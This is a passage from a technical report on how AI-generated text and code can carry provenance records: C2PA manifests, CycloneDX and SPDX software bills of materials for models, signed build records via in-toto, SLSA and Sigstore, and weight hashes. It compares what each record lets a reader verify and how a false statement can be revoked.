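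For ordinary prose, the software can encode the manifest as invisible characters at the end of the text, which can survive copying and pasting. For web pages, it can use a tag in the page's header. For source code, it puts a short block in a comment, in a format that writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text* also implements. If Patchwright used this method for its date-parsing fix, the file might begin:

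```
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- https://northmere.example/81f2.c2pa -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
def parse_date(text):
```

The address leads to the manifest, which contains a hash of the file without this block. The block can also contain the manifest itself.

The method suits a finished file better than one that people keep editing. If a developer fixes a typo or a formatting tool changes the spacing, the hash no longer matches, so Patchwright would have to sign the file again after every edit. Copying one function into another file would leave the comment behind, and deleting the comment is easy.

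A commit also usually changes parts of several files, while each manifest covers a whole file. A signed record that refers to the commit's identifier would probably fit code better, because Git computes that identifier from the contents of every file in the project. The record would still lose its link to the code if someone squash-merged the commit.

None of the upload audits covered text, so they don't show how often manifests for text survive uploading. A model name in the "software agent" field would still be only the signer's claim, as it is for pictures.

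### Software bills of materials

An SBOM lists what a product contains. If researchers discover a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for products that use it. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both can record each component's name, version, supplier and hash, and how the components depend on each other.

Both formats now cover AI. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, and SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI systems and datasets. This is a shortened CycloneDX entry for an invented open-weight model:

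```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "alder-8b",
  "version": "2.0",
  "publisher": "Northmere",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b2e47..." }],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "code generation",
      "datasets": [{ "type": "dataset", "name": "public-code-2025" }]
    }
  }
}
```

CycloneDX requires only a type and a name in a model's entry, so a supplier can leave out the training data or the older model that the new one was built from. The format does have a field for earlier models, which Cursor could have used to record that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. If that field is blank, a reader can't tell whether there was no base model or the company chose not to name it.

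Different tools can also produce different lists for the same software, because they examine different evidence. Suppose a project's settings file names three libraries, which depend on 40 others, and a developer has also pasted in code from another library. A tool that reads only the settings file will list three components, while one that inspects the installed packages will list 43. Neither will find the pasted code unless it also compares the source with known libraries.

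Models are harder to list accurately than libraries. A scanner that finds "larch-4.1" in Patchwright's settings can add it to the SBOM, but the software is only set up to request that model, and a different one may respond.

Sharif points out that both formats record a model's history without verifying it cryptographically. Sharif's proposal adds signatures, but these can't confirm every entry. Its sample record for training data puts one signature over a hash of the collection, the number of documents and the entry "all_licensed": true. The developer can use the hash to prove that a particular document was in the collection, but not that they had a licence for every document or that the model wasn't also trained on something else.

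### From lists to signed build records

Software projects have partly addressed this problem by having the build service, rather than the developer, record where a program came from. Three projects supply the main parts:

- in-toto defines a format for signed statements about a file, which it identifies by its hash.
- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of protection for build records. At the first level a record merely exists. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps.
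- Sigstore lets a build service sign without storing a long-term key. The service proves its identity, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and puts the signature in a public log.

Encypher's library for C2PA text has such a record on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. It includes these details:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| File | c2pa_text-2.1.0.tar.gz |
| SHA-256 hash | 89c60983... |
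| Source | encypherai/c2pa-text, commit 748f3559 |
| Instructions that published it | c2pa-text.yaml |
| Machine | Hosted by GitHub |
| Entry in Sigstore's log | 1704046350 |

To check the record, a user hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the hash in the table, then verifies the signature and the log entry. The source and commit are more reliable than a typed label because GitHub's service supplied them when the publishing job ran, so Encypher couldn't simply type in another project's name.

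The record shows where the package came from, but not whether the code is safe or who wrote it. If an agent had written commit 748f3559, the record would look the same.

A similar service could run Patchwright and sign a record of each session. This would rule out many forgeries and errors in the harness version, the address it contacted, the starting commit and the time, but the model's name would still come from Northmere.

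### What a hash of the weights settles

Sigstore's model-signing tool applies the same idea to models. The developer signs a list of hashes for the model's files, and anyone who downloads the files can check that they match what the developer released. A company that runs an open model such as alder-8b can use this to confirm which weights it has on its own machines.

A hash mismatch doesn't always mean that someone substituted another model, since compressing the weights also changes the hash. Sharif's signed record of the compression lists the rounding error in each layer, which anyone with both the original and compressed weights could recompute. Anyone without the original would have to trust whoever signed the record.

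The hash is much less useful for a hosted model, because the client never receives a file to check. Sharif notes that Sigstore protects stored model files but doesn't cover the answers a model produces. Connecting the hash to an answer requires evidence from the running service, such as attestation by protected hardware.

### How agent declarations compare

| Record | Who signs | What a reader can check | What survives copying | Who can revoke |
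|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | The camera, editing program or AI service | Signature, certificate and file hash | Exact copies keep it, but uploads often remove it | The certificate's issuer, though validators may not check |
| SBOM | Often nobody, sometimes the supplier | The format, and the hashes of any files the reader has | A separate file that people can leave behind | The supplier can publish a correction |
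| Signed build record | The build service | Signature, file hash, source and build instructions | Any exact copy of the file matches the hash | The package index can withdraw the file, but the log entry remains |
| Agent's commit trailer | Usually nobody | Only that the text is there | Copies of the repository keep it, but copied code doesn't | Anyone who can rewrite the history can delete it |

Signing trailers would make later changes detectable, but the Nikon case suggests that agents would also need a way to withdraw only the false statements. Suppose Northmere discovers that it served larch-mini under the name larch-4.1 for one afternoon. If it revoked its signing key, years of correct receipts would fail verification along with the false ones. It would do better to keep the key and publish a signed list of the affected replies. Clients would have to check that list automatically, since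 Horshack's images still looked genuine in validators that ignored revocation.

Some laws now rely on machine-readable records of origin. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI output since 2 August 2026, with a four-month grace period for existing systems. Otsuka and colleagues date China's labelling rules to September 2025. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, will require manufacturers to keep SBOMs from December 2027. The AI Act's marking rule concerns whether AI generated something, so a provider can probably comply without naming the model.
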